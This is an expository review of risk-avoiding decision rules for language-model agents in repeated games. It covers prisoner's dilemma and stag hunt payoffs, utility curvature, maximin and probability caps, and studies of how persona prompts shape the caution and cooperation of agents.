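# Risk-avoiding strategies for language-model agents in repeated social games

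## Repeated games, language-model players and the risks they face

A risk-avoiding strategy gives up some average payoff in exchange for protection against bad outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance. This is harder to define in a game with several players, because much of the danger comes from what others will do, and because one player's caution changes what the others can expect. The problem is now a practical one, since people use language models as agents to negotiate contracts and buy supplies, as Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. A cautious agent may protect its user from a cheat, but it may also refuse a deal that would have left everyone better off. Which of these happens depends largely on the game, as two very small games show.

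### Two payoff tables

Game theorists describe a game by its players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for several rounds and see what happened earlier, so a player can respond in round five to what the other did in round four. In early 1950, before the prisoner's dilemma had its name, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play one hundred rounds of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

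In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns at defecting is also worse than mutual cooperation, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 per round.

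The stag hunt has no such temptation. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each hunter wants to hunt whatever they expect the other to hunt, whether stag or hare. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing action alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, mutual defection. The flat payoff of 2 for a hare is a simplification that the philosopher Skyrms also uses in *The Stag Hunt*. Skyrms adds that hare hunting might pay slightly better when the other hunter is not competing for hares, but that this would barely change the problem of trust.

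In the simplest sense, the safe action is the one with the better worst case. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do, and a maximin strategy guarantees this payoff. The security level is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting guarantees it, and 2 in the stag hunt, where hunting hare does.

Within a single round, playing safe can lower an agent's expected payoff in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that the partner cooperates, or hunts stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, whatever *p* is, so even a reckless player would defect. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 3*p* on average and hunting hare always earns 2, so stag is the better bet once *p* exceeds two-thirds. An agent that hunts hare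 when its partner is certain to hunt stag earns one point less than it could have.

Defection is safer than cooperation only in that its minimum payoff is higher. Its payoff of 1 or 5 varies more than cooperation's 0 or 3. Hunting hare, by contrast, has both a higher minimum payoff than hunting stag and a payoff that never varies. Anyone who tells an agent to "avoid risk" therefore has to decide whether they mean a higher minimum or less variation, which requires the formal definitions of risk aversion.

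### How an agent plays, and for how long

A language model retains nothing between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that builds each prompt, reads the answer and keeps track of the state. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues) set out a routine for repeated games that Affonso later followed. The program turns the payoff table into sentences (such as "if you choose J and the other player chooses F"), adds a record of the rounds so far and a question about the next choice, and sends the text to the model. Once both players have answered, it works out the payoffs, adds a line to each player's record and asks again. An agent that holds a betrayal against its partner is responding to a sentence in the prompt, so deleting that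 sentence also removes the grudge.

Small decisions by the experimenter can change the game. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral pairs of letters and shuffled their order, so that models would not react to the words. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used colours instead, over 100 rounds, and compared a fixed opponent with one that changed between rounds. In the changing condition, the prompt left out the current opponent's history, so the model could not reward or punish that opponent for earlier moves.

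The program also needs a rule for answers that are not legal actions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that even a one-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) can be any item in the model's vocabulary, while the game has only two actions. In its training procedure, an illegal answer earns a penalty, and if the other player answered legally, that player's record of the round is discarded. An experimenter who instead counted every illegal answer as a defection would measure more defection.

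The number of rounds left is the horizon, and players may know it exactly, not know it, or know only the odds of another round. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might face a partner that cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every remaining round. Defecting from the start earns the agent 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while cooperating throughout earns 30. Defecting was safe and gave up no points in a single round, but here it earns 16 points less than cooperating.

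A player does better still by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which earns 32, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate. But if both players see this, they both expect defection in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it requires a known last round. John Nash, commenting on Flood and Dresher's draft, pointed out that indefinite repetition is equivalent to a fixed chance of stopping after each round, and that the unforgiving strategy just described is then an equilibrium. With the payoffs above and a chance *d* of another round, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and immediate defection is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when *d* is one-half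 or more.

Models differ widely in how they treat a known last round. Affonso told 25 models that they would play ten rounds in a set of cooperation games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in this table. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round one and still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then dropped to zero. GPT-5 Nano's stayed below 3 per cent in every round. Affonso puts people's final-round cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma at 10 to 20 per cent. The stag hunt has no comparable endgame problem, since a hunter who expects cooperation has no reason to defect in the last round.

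### Three sources of risk

Chance events are the most familiar source of risk. If hunting hare gave 4 or 0 on a coin toss instead of a sure 2, the average payoff would be the same, but the action would no longer be safe because the hunter could get nothing. A random ending to the game is also a chance event.

In both tables, the two players' choices fully determine the payoffs, so the agent is uncertain only about what its partner will choose. This strategic risk differs from the risk in a coin toss because the partner is also trying to predict what the agent will do. If each hunter suspects that the other is nervous, both hunt hares, even though the stag is no harder to catch.

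An agent may also not know the odds it faces. It may know that its partner hunts stag 70 per cent of the time, or it may have to estimate the rate from a few rounds. Suppose the partner has a fixed rate, with all rates equally likely before play begins, and has hunted stag in six of the first eight rounds. The estimate for round nine is also 70 per cent, so stag has a slightly higher expected payoff than hare, 2.1 points against 2. But there is a 38 per cent chance that the true rate is below two-thirds, which would make hare the better choice. An agent that considers only average payoffs would choose stag whether the rate was known or estimated. An agent that dislikes unknown odds might choose stag only when it knew the rate.

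Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, put models in roughly this position. The prompt gave the payoffs and the full history of play, but the model had to infer the fixed probabilities with which the opponent chose between two actions. More rounds reduce this kind of ignorance, at least while the other player's behavior doesn't change. A partner that reacts to the agent's choices is harder to learn about, because an agent that hunts hare while it gathers evidence gives the partner a reason to do the same.

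### Cooperation, exploitation and how to measure them

Cooperation means choosing the action that gives both players more when both choose it, which is cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and hunting stag in the stag hunt. Exploitation means gaining at another player's expense. An agent is exploited when it cooperates and its partner defects, and it exploits its partner when the roles are reversed. The stag hunt as given has no exploitation by this definition, because a player who hunts hare gets 2 points whatever the other player does, even though a player left to hunt stag alone loses 3.

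Researchers usually report the cooperation rate (the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates), the agent's own payoff, and the joint payoff of both players. These measures can support different conclusions. Affonso gives a sample game in which both players cooperate for four rounds, then the partner defects for two while the agent keeps cooperating. The agent's cooperation rate is 100 per cent and the joint payoff is 34 out of a possible 36, but the agent has 12 points and its partner has 22. The joint payoff barely reflects the exploitation because, in this payoff table, a one-sided defection lowers it by only one point.

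Cooperation rates also depend on who the partner is. Affonso's overall rates range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. This difference in partners doesn't fully explain the gap, because after a round in which the partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 per cent.

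The same difficulty was present when this line of research began. Akata and colleagues first posted *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* in May 2023, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as players. The 2025 journal version added other models and human participants. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the rest. Akata and colleagues used different payoffs (8 each for mutual cooperation, 10 and 0 when one side defects, 5 each for mutual defection), so nine defections against a cooperator earned GPT-4 90 points, where nine rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned it 72. The pair's total over ten rounds was 100 instead of 154. This could be caution after a betrayal or exploitation of a partner that had started cooperating, and the choices alone don't show which. When the prompt mentioned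 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

### What a valid answer proves

An agent can make only legal moves and still play worse than a player that picks moves at random. Lucca (2026), in *Legal Is Not Good*, tested models on a newly written strategy game that none could have seen in training. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, gave invalid answers on 98 per cent of decisions when they replied in free text. Restricting them to a numbered list of legal moves eliminated the invalid answers, but both still lost to the random player. The Llama model won 5 games of 50 and the Ministral model won 1. Shuffling the list did not solve the problem for two similar models that Lucca ran locally. Bespoke Nimble, a model built to rank options instead of writing text, also made only legal moves and beat the random player in all 50 games. Lucca tested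 no frontier model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest agents would play.

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) warns that classic games may already be in a model's training text, in which case the model could repeat the textbook move without working anything out. Models can also fail to use payoffs they have read correctly. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a small Qwen model looked up payoffs perfectly but got only 16.7 per cent of expected-payoff calculations right. A model may also misunderstand the goal. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used a prisoner's dilemma in which players were meant to minimise their penalties. In one condition, with a Vietnamese prompt and penalties at a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise them, although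 its moves were presumably all legal.

A model may fail to use information it has inferred about its opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical readout on the internal activity of three open-weight models to estimate the opponent's strategy. Playing the best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. The prompt allowed only a single-letter answer, which may explain part of the shortfall. The models also tended to favour particular letters. This matters for studies of caution because an agent that keeps hunting hare may be avoiding risk or just favouring the letter that stands for hare.

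## What makes a decision rule risk-avoiding

A cautious rule can aim to reduce variation in outcomes, raise the minimum outcome, or keep the chance of a bad outcome below some limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) similarly sorts rules for learning agents into risk-sensitive, worst-case and constrained criteria. These rules often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different choices even in simple gambles.

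### Concave utility and certainty equivalents

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function *u*(*x*), which gives a value to each amount of money *x*. The agent chooses the option with the highest average utility, even if another option has a higher average payoff. If the function is concave, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Losing 50 dollars then lowers utility more than gaining 50 dollars raises it, so the agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

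The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. The risk premium, or insurance premium, is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this premium to a measure of risk aversion at each level of wealth *w*. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, write Pratt's measure as *r*(*w*) = −*u*″(*w*)/*u*′(*w*), the curvature of the utility function divided by its slope.

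Under constant absolute risk aversion, this measure is the same at every level of wealth. The utility function is *u*(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), with *a* above zero. Its slope is *a* exp(−*ax*) and its second derivative is −*a*² exp(−*ax*), so *r* is simply *a*. To find the certainty equivalent *C* of a gamble *X*, set the utility of *C* equal to the average utility of the gamble, writing E for the average:

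−exp(−*aC*) = −E[exp(−*aX*)], so *C* = −(1/*a*) ln E[exp(−*aX*)].

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models towards this function. They work through a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, with *a* = 0.01 per dollar. The average of exp(−0.01*X*) is 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5, or 0.684, so the flip is worth −100 ln 0.684, or about 38 dollars, to the agent. The flip pays 50 dollars on average, so the risk premium is about 12 dollars. This agent takes a sure 40 dollars over the flip, but the flip over a sure 5 dollars.

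The effect of *a* depends on the unit in which payoffs are measured. In the stag hunt, where a stag is worth 3 points and a hare 2, an agent with *a* = 0.01 per point hunts stag once the chance that its partner will do the same passes 67 per cent, which is practically the same threshold as for an agent that ignores risk. An agent with *a* = 1 per point requires a chance above 91 per cent. An experimenter who copies a coefficient from a study in dollars into a game in points may therefore get an agent with no noticeable caution.

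Constant absolute risk aversion also makes long shots nearly worthless. Utility can never rise above zero, however large the prize, so with *a* = 0.01 a coin flip between nothing and a billion dollars is worth only 69 dollars. The economist Matthew Rabin cites an example by Hansson in which someone with this kind of utility is indifferent between a sure 7 dollars and a 50 per cent chance of winning 21 dollars. That person must prefer the 7 dollars to any gamble with less than about a 38 per cent chance of winning, whatever the prize.

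### Maximin and probability caps

A maximin agent takes a sure 5 dollars over the coin flip, and would take even a sure cent, because the flip can pay nothing. Raising *a* eventually has the same effect. The utility rule also prefers the sure 5 dollars when *a* is above about 0.14, and Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) note in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that the certainty equivalent approaches the worst outcome as risk aversion grows without limit.

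Maximin can be sensible when the safe option earns only slightly less on average. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which one plan earns 311 points on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. Both plans bring the same small reward later. Giving up one point on average to avoid a possible loss of 266 seems reasonable. But a maximin agent would give up any number of points on average for the same protection, however unlikely the bad case. García and Fernández also describe tests by Gaskett, who tried a worst-case learning method in a simulated world with a cliff and found it extremely pessimistic.

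A probability cap needs two numbers, the payoff at or below which an outcome counts as bad and the highest chance of a bad outcome that the agent may accept. For example, an agent might consider only options with at most a 10 per cent chance of a payoff of zero or less, then pick the one with the highest average payoff.

| Choice | Utility rule, *a* = 0.01 | Maximin | 10 per cent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
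| Sure $40, or an even chance of $100 | Sure $40 | Sure $40 | Sure $40 |
| Sure $5, or an even chance of $100 | Gamble | Sure $5 | Sure $5 |
| Sure $5, or a 95 per cent chance of $100 | Gamble | Sure $5 | Gamble |
| Sure $40, or a 95 per cent chance of $100 and a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,000 | Sure $40 | Sure $40 | Gamble |

In the last row, which is the most worrying, the capped agent takes the gamble because it averages 45 dollars and breaks the limit only 5 per cent of the time. An agent with *a* = 0.01 would pay 700 dollars to get out of it. A cap limits how often bad outcomes happen, but the size of the loss matters only through the average. A cap can also rule out every option. If a bad outcome means ending up with less than 10 dollars, both options in the second row break the cap, so the rule needs to specify what the agent does in that case.

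Paul Samuelson showed in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that a related rule, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off, can produce circular preferences. Suppose X has a 51 per cent chance of gaining 1 dollar and otherwise loses 100, Y does nothing, and Z has a 51 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar and otherwise gains 100. Under this rule you would choose X over Y and Y over Z, since each choice has a 51 per cent chance of leaving you better off. But if X and Z are independent, you would also choose Z over X, because Z does better about 74 per cent of the time.

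### One round or the whole game

In a repeated game, the designer also has to specify whether a rule applies to each round or to the total. In a ten-round stag hunt, for example, an agent that must be sure of 2 points in every round can never hunt stag, but one that must be sure of 16 points over the whole game can try it twice, because hunting hare in the other eight rounds guarantees 16 points.

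Samuelson once offered some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One of them refused, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A maximin agent would refuse the hundred as well, because it could lose 10,000 dollars. The colleague was thinking of the probability of a loss, which falls from a half on one toss to about 1 in 2,300 on a hundred. A 10 per cent cap on that probability forbids one bet and allows a hundred, but its results in between can be odd. It allows nine bets but not ten, because three wins are enough to break even in nine tosses but not in ten.

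Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser should refuse the hundred bets if they would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the hundred. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, they would rather skip the last one. The 99th toss then becomes the last, so they would skip it for the same reason, and so on back to the first. The result does not cover people who would accept the bet once they were richer.

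Under constant absolute risk aversion the whole sequence takes one line to value. If *X* and *Y* are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages:

E[exp(−*a*(*X* + *Y*))] = E[exp(−*aX*)] × E[exp(−*aY*)].

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −1/*a* turns the product into a sum, so the certainty equivalent of the two gambles together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. One coin flip for 100 dollars is worth 38 dollars, so two are worth 76. With *a* = 0.01, Samuelson's bet is worth minus 35.54 dollars, and a hundred of them are worth minus 3,554. Many people would call that too cautious, because a hundred bets win 5,000 dollars on average and almost never lose money overall.

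Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each to win 2 dollars or lose 1. The utility rule supports this, since it values the hundred bets at 48.87 dollars in total, just below their average payoff of 50. The agent becomes nearly risk-neutral when a risk is split into small pieces, but not when more risks of the original size are added.

Certainty equivalents do not add up in this way for other utility functions. With *u*(*x*) = √*x*, an agent that starts with no money values one flip for 100 dollars at 25 dollars, but two together at 73. If it is offered a sure 30 dollars in place of each flip, it accepts both offers when it considers each flip separately, and refuses both when it considers the pair. Mu and colleagues state that, among agents who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (including the limiting case of no risk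 aversion) make choices that never depend on independent background risks.

Deciding case by case can even produce a combination of choices that is strictly worse than another available combination. *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) gives an example adapted from Tversky and Kahneman. People choose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25 per cent chance of £10, and also between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £10. Many take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, which leaves them with a 25 per cent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing £7.60. The opposite choices give the same odds with 10 pence more in either case. In the laboratory, 28 per cent of participants chose the worse pair for real money, but none did when Rabin and Weizsäcker listed the four combinations side by side. They also proved that anyone who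 decides separately, and whose risk aversion is not constant, will choose a worse combination of this kind in some pair of independent choices.

A language model that answers one prompt per round could easily decide this way, as could two agents that work for the same user without consulting each other. Mu and colleagues prove that separate decision-makers can avoid such combinations in general only if they share a preference with additive certainty equivalents. Outside expected utility, this condition also allows weighted averages of the certainty equivalents for different values of *a*.

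Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average payoff also gives certainty equivalents that add across independent gambles, because their variances add. Whitmeyer (2026) proved in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* that this is the only additive form that never rewards extra spread and gives a finite value to every gamble with a finite variance. The exponential rule gives no finite value to some gambles with very large possible losses, which do not occur in a game with a fixed payoff table. But a variance penalty can make an agent choose an action that has a lower payoff whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, against a partner who cooperates half the time, defecting has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, while cooperating has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. An agent that subtracts the full variance scores defection at −1 and cooperation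 at −0.75, so it cooperates because of the penalty, not because it trusts its partner.

These calculations assume that rounds are independent, which is rarely true when the partner stays the same. Suppose an agent with *a* = 0.1 per point sees an 80 per cent chance that its partner will hunt stag. If rounds were independent, ten rounds of stag would be worth 23.2 points, against 20 for hare. If instead the partner either always hunts stag (80 per cent likely) or never does, committing to stag for ten rounds is worth only 14.3, because the second type of partner would make all ten rounds fail. Trying stag once and switching to hare if it fails is worth 26.2. A rule that evaluates each round separately accounts for neither the risk of committing to stag nor the value of learning the partner's type from one trial.

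In two evolutionary simulations, avoiding risk gave less of an advantage when individuals gambled repeatedly. In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation*, Hintze, Olson and colleagues (2013) gave each simulated individual an inherited chance of winning a gamble, and set the prize so that every gamble paid 1 on average. Individuals reproduced in proportion to their winnings. In populations of 100 that gambled once in a lifetime, the average inherited chance of winning rose to 0.69, whereas drift alone would have left it at 0.5. Repeating the gamble weakened this preference for safety, but in small populations it persisted with as many as ten repetitions. In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) compared a sure 10 with an even chance of 5 or 15, and found a smaller effect. The safe type took over in 54 per cent of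 runs with one decision per lifetime, and had no detectable advantage with ten. When only the top tenth of individuals could reproduce, the risky type did better.

Repetition matters because success depends on an individual's share of the population's total winnings, and luck affects that share less over many gambles. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion cares about its own total winnings instead, so it finds the hundredth bet as unattractive as the first. The two simulations are weak evidence about how cautious an agent should be in a repeated social game, because neither included a partner who responds, and every gamble had the same average payoff as the safe choice, so caution did not lower average winnings.

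### Caution and its look-alikes

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, so an agent's choices depend on the starting point from which it measures gains and losses. Suppose an agent counts losses double but is otherwise neutral to risk. If it can choose between a sure 40 dollars and a coin flip for 100, it takes the flip because neither option involves a loss. If it already has the 40 dollars and is offered a flip that wins 60 or loses 40, it refuses. The final amounts are the same in both cases, and an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would keep the 40 dollars both times. Samuelson's colleague said he refused his bet because he would feel the 100-dollar loss more than the 200-dollar gain, which sounds more like loss aversion.

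Dislike of unknown odds is also distinct, because a concave utility function does not produce it. In a single round, an agent that maximises expected utility treats an estimated probability exactly like a known one.

Distrust is a belief about the partner, whereas risk aversion is an attitude to gambles. A risk-averse agent with *a* = 1 per point hunts hare even if it thinks its partner is 75 per cent likely to hunt stag. An agent that ignores risk also hunts hare if it puts that chance at 50 per cent. If both agents saw evidence that the partner hunts stag 80 per cent of the time, only the second would switch to stag.

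Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, met this problem in data from people. In their ten-round trust game, an investor receives 20 units each round and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Low investment looks like distrust, but it could also come from caution, so Hula and colleagues gave the investor a separate risk parameter, ω, which multiplies the money kept:

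value to investor = ω × (20 − amount sent) + amount returned.

If an investor sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30. Looking only at the current round, sending is worthwhile for an investor with ω = 1 if more than 10 units come back, and for one with ω = 1.4 if more than 14 do. An investor with ω = 1 who expects 9 back will therefore keep the money to avoid losing 1 unit. An investor with ω = 1.4 who expects 13 back will also keep it, despite expecting a profit of 3.

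Adding the parameter ω lowered the model's average error score on the choices of 93 investors from 12.94 to 9.68, where random guessing scores 16.1. In simulations, a cooperative trustee could win over a moderately cautious investor in the early rounds. When ω was 1.6 or 1.8, though, investment could stay low throughout, and the investor's other traits were then almost impossible to infer from the choices. A trustee who believed that ω was above 1.4 expected too little investment to make building trust worthwhile, and so returned little. An investor with a reputation for caution may therefore get the low returns that a distrustful investor expects.

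Hula and colleagues call ω a form of social risk aversion, but it is not risk aversion in Pratt's sense, because an investor with ω = 1.4 would refuse to swap 10 units even for a guaranteed 13. With a language model, an experimenter can easily test why the agent refuses to invest by changing the prompt. The experimenter first replaces the partner with a random device and states odds that match the partner's actual behaviour. If the agent now invests, it was probably worried about the partner or about unknown odds. If it still refuses, the experimenter can offer the guaranteed 13, which a risk-averse agent will accept but an agent that overvalues what it already holds will not.

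## Writing a cautious rule into the prompt

The easiest way to make an agent cautious is to add a sentence or two to its prompt. Researchers have mostly used four kinds of text. A trait label names the attitude, as in "You are risk averse". A personality description lists broader qualities, usually from the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), so the model has to infer how such a person would respond to a gamble. A biography gives an age, a job and some hobbies, which requires the model to infer even more. The fourth kind combines an attitude with an intention, describing the agent as believing that risk is unwise and leaning towards the safer option when a choice involves risk.

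These rules usually don't contain a number. Unlike a utility function or a probability cap, "prefer the safer option" doesn't specify how much average payoff an agent should give up for safety, so the model has to set the amount itself and may set an extreme one.

### Eight texts and one foraging task

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) wanted agents with different attitudes to risk. They wrote eight attitude-and-intention texts and tested each on 50 agents playing alone, before pairing agents to make joint decisions. All the agents ran on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

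Each agent foraged for 120 rounds along a line of nine steps. A successful round earned the square of the step number in points, from 1 at step 1 to 81 at step 9. Two predators, one more dangerous than the other, attacked more often further along the line, and an attacked agent lost 10 points and the round's reward. The agents knew the rewards and the size of the loss, but they had to learn the odds of an attack from a table of their own past rounds. Only the persona text differed between agents. The task instructions told them all to earn as many points as they could.

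To measure each agent's attitude to risk, Okada and colleagues fitted a formula to its choices. If a step pays *r* points and the agent believes it will escape attack there with probability *V*, the step is worth

*V* × *r*^θ − (1 − *V*) × 10^θ.

The exponent θ is the risk curvature. At θ = 1 the formula gives the average payoff, so the agent is neutral to risk. Below 1, large rewards count for less than their size, and the agent stops closer to home. At θ = 0 every reward and every loss counts as 1, so only the chance of escaping matters. Here is how three steps compare, with made-up odds of attack:

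| Step | Chance of attack | Value at θ = 1 | Value at θ = 0.33 | Value at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (1 point) | 2% | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Step 3 (9 points) | 10% | 7.10 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Step 7 (49 points) | 50% | 19.50 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The neutral agent goes to step 7, the agent with θ = 0.33 stops at step 3, and the agent with θ = 0 stays at step 1. Unlike the coefficient *a* of constant absolute risk aversion, θ does not depend on the unit of payoff. Multiplying all the rewards and the loss by ten multiplies every value in a column by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.

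The eight texts gave these results:

| What the text expressed | Average curvature (95% interval) | Name in the later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe, sure option | 0.00 (no variation) | Not used |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean towards the safer option | 0.00 (no variation) | Not used |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.41) | Averse |
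| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward justifies it; be bold only when that pays on balance | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.63) | Not used |
| Risk and safety matter about equally; no strong intention | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.75) | Neutral |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 (1.34 to 1.45) | Risky |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 (1.39 to 1.47) | Not used |
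| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; take the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 (1.42 to 1.51) | Not used |

All 100 agents given one of the two texts that plainly recommended safety chose step 1 in all 120 rounds, even though one of the texts only asked them to lean towards safety. They could earn at most 1 point per round. In the later experiment, agents with the "averse" text averaged 7.7 points per round over the second half of their solo rounds, compared with 11.6 for agents with no persona text.

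The curvature of 0 is the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed, so it shouldn't be read as a precise measurement. An agent that never moves gives no information about how large a reward would make it move.

In the final prompt for their "averse" agents, Okada and colleagues described the best choice as "the one with the highest average payoff" and told the agents not to lean bold or cautious. An agent that followed this prompt perfectly would have a curvature of 1. The agents that received it had a curvature of 0.33, well below the 0.70 of those that gave risk and safety about equal weight. The prompt that came closest to defining risk neutrality therefore produced the most cautious agents that still moved. It was a reasonable choice for an experiment that needed agents with clearly different behaviour, but anyone who reads only that the agents were "risk-averse" will guess wrong about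 what their prompt contained.

### From the words to the behaviour

The two cautious texts may have worked exactly as written. Every round of the task involves risk, and step 1 is always the safest option, so an agent that treats "lean toward the safer option" as a rule for each choice will pick step 1 every time. The text sets no limit on how many points the agent should give up for safety, though a person might infer one from the word "lean". When applied to each choice in this way, the instruction is close to maximin, because no reward is large enough to justify any extra danger.

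The agents were also in a learning trap, because an agent that stays at step 1 never finds out whether step 2 or 3 is almost as safe. Each new row in its table only records another round at step 1. An experimenter could test how much this matters by stating the odds of attack in the prompt. If the agent still stayed at step 1 when step 2 was only slightly more dangerous and had four times the payoff, the cause would be the prompt's wording rather than the lack of evidence.

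The opposite instruction, to lean towards the bolder option, did not push agents to the other end of the line. In the later experiment they averaged a little over step 7. They still responded to danger, going further against the less dangerous predator in the eight-text test, whereas the cautious agents did not respond to reward at all. The bold agents also earned the most, 14.7 points per round, despite being attacked in 58 per cent of rounds.

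It is harder to explain why the average-payoff text made agents cautious. Perhaps they weighed gains and losses evenly but overestimated the chance of an attack. Their fitted learning rate was 0.94 out of a possible 1, which means a single early attack could change their estimates a lot. But agents with the neutral text had almost the same learning rate, 0.89, and still went further, so this can't be the whole explanation.

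Okada and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between the intended boldness of five of the texts and the fitted curvature. A rank correlation measures only whether the order matches, so this result doesn't show that the texts give fine control. The five curvatures were 0, 0, 0.70, 1.40 and 1.46, and a designer who wanted a mildly cautious agent would find nothing suitable among them. The two intermediate values came from texts about average payoffs and fair risks. Dhoot and colleagues distinguish an instruction to choose the safer option from a standing preference in which extra resources are worth less and less. With such a preference, a large enough reward can outweigh a small risk.

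### Labels, personality descriptions and no persona at all

In a smaller pilot with the same model, Okada and colleagues compared three of the four kinds of text. They wrote five levels for each, from cautious to bold, and ran ten agents per level.

| Kind of text | Rank correlation with curvature | Range of average curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude and intention | 0.92 | 0.00 to 1.34 |
| Trait label ("You are a moderately risk-tolerant person") | 0.93 | 0.00 to 1.35 |
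| Big Five description | 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.92 |

The trait labels did as well as the attitude-and-intention texts on both measures, and they also reached zero at the cautious end. The Big Five descriptions covered about two-thirds of the range and never produced an agent bolder than neutral on average. Okada and colleagues also object that the Big Five texts changed how the agents learned as well as their attitude to risk. Their figures give this objection little support, because the average learning rate varied less between levels for the Big Five (0.41) than for attitude and intention (0.63) or labels (0.75).

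They chose the attitude-and-intention format partly because psychological theory holds that an intention about a specific action predicts behaviour better than a broad trait does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) had tested this idea on 11 models. In a card game about risk, the correlation between a model's stated intentions and its play was 0.22 when both came in one conversation and 0.12 when they came in separate conversations. Big Five scores predicted essentially nothing. These correlations are weak, and they measure how well questionnaires predict behaviour, not whether instructions change it.

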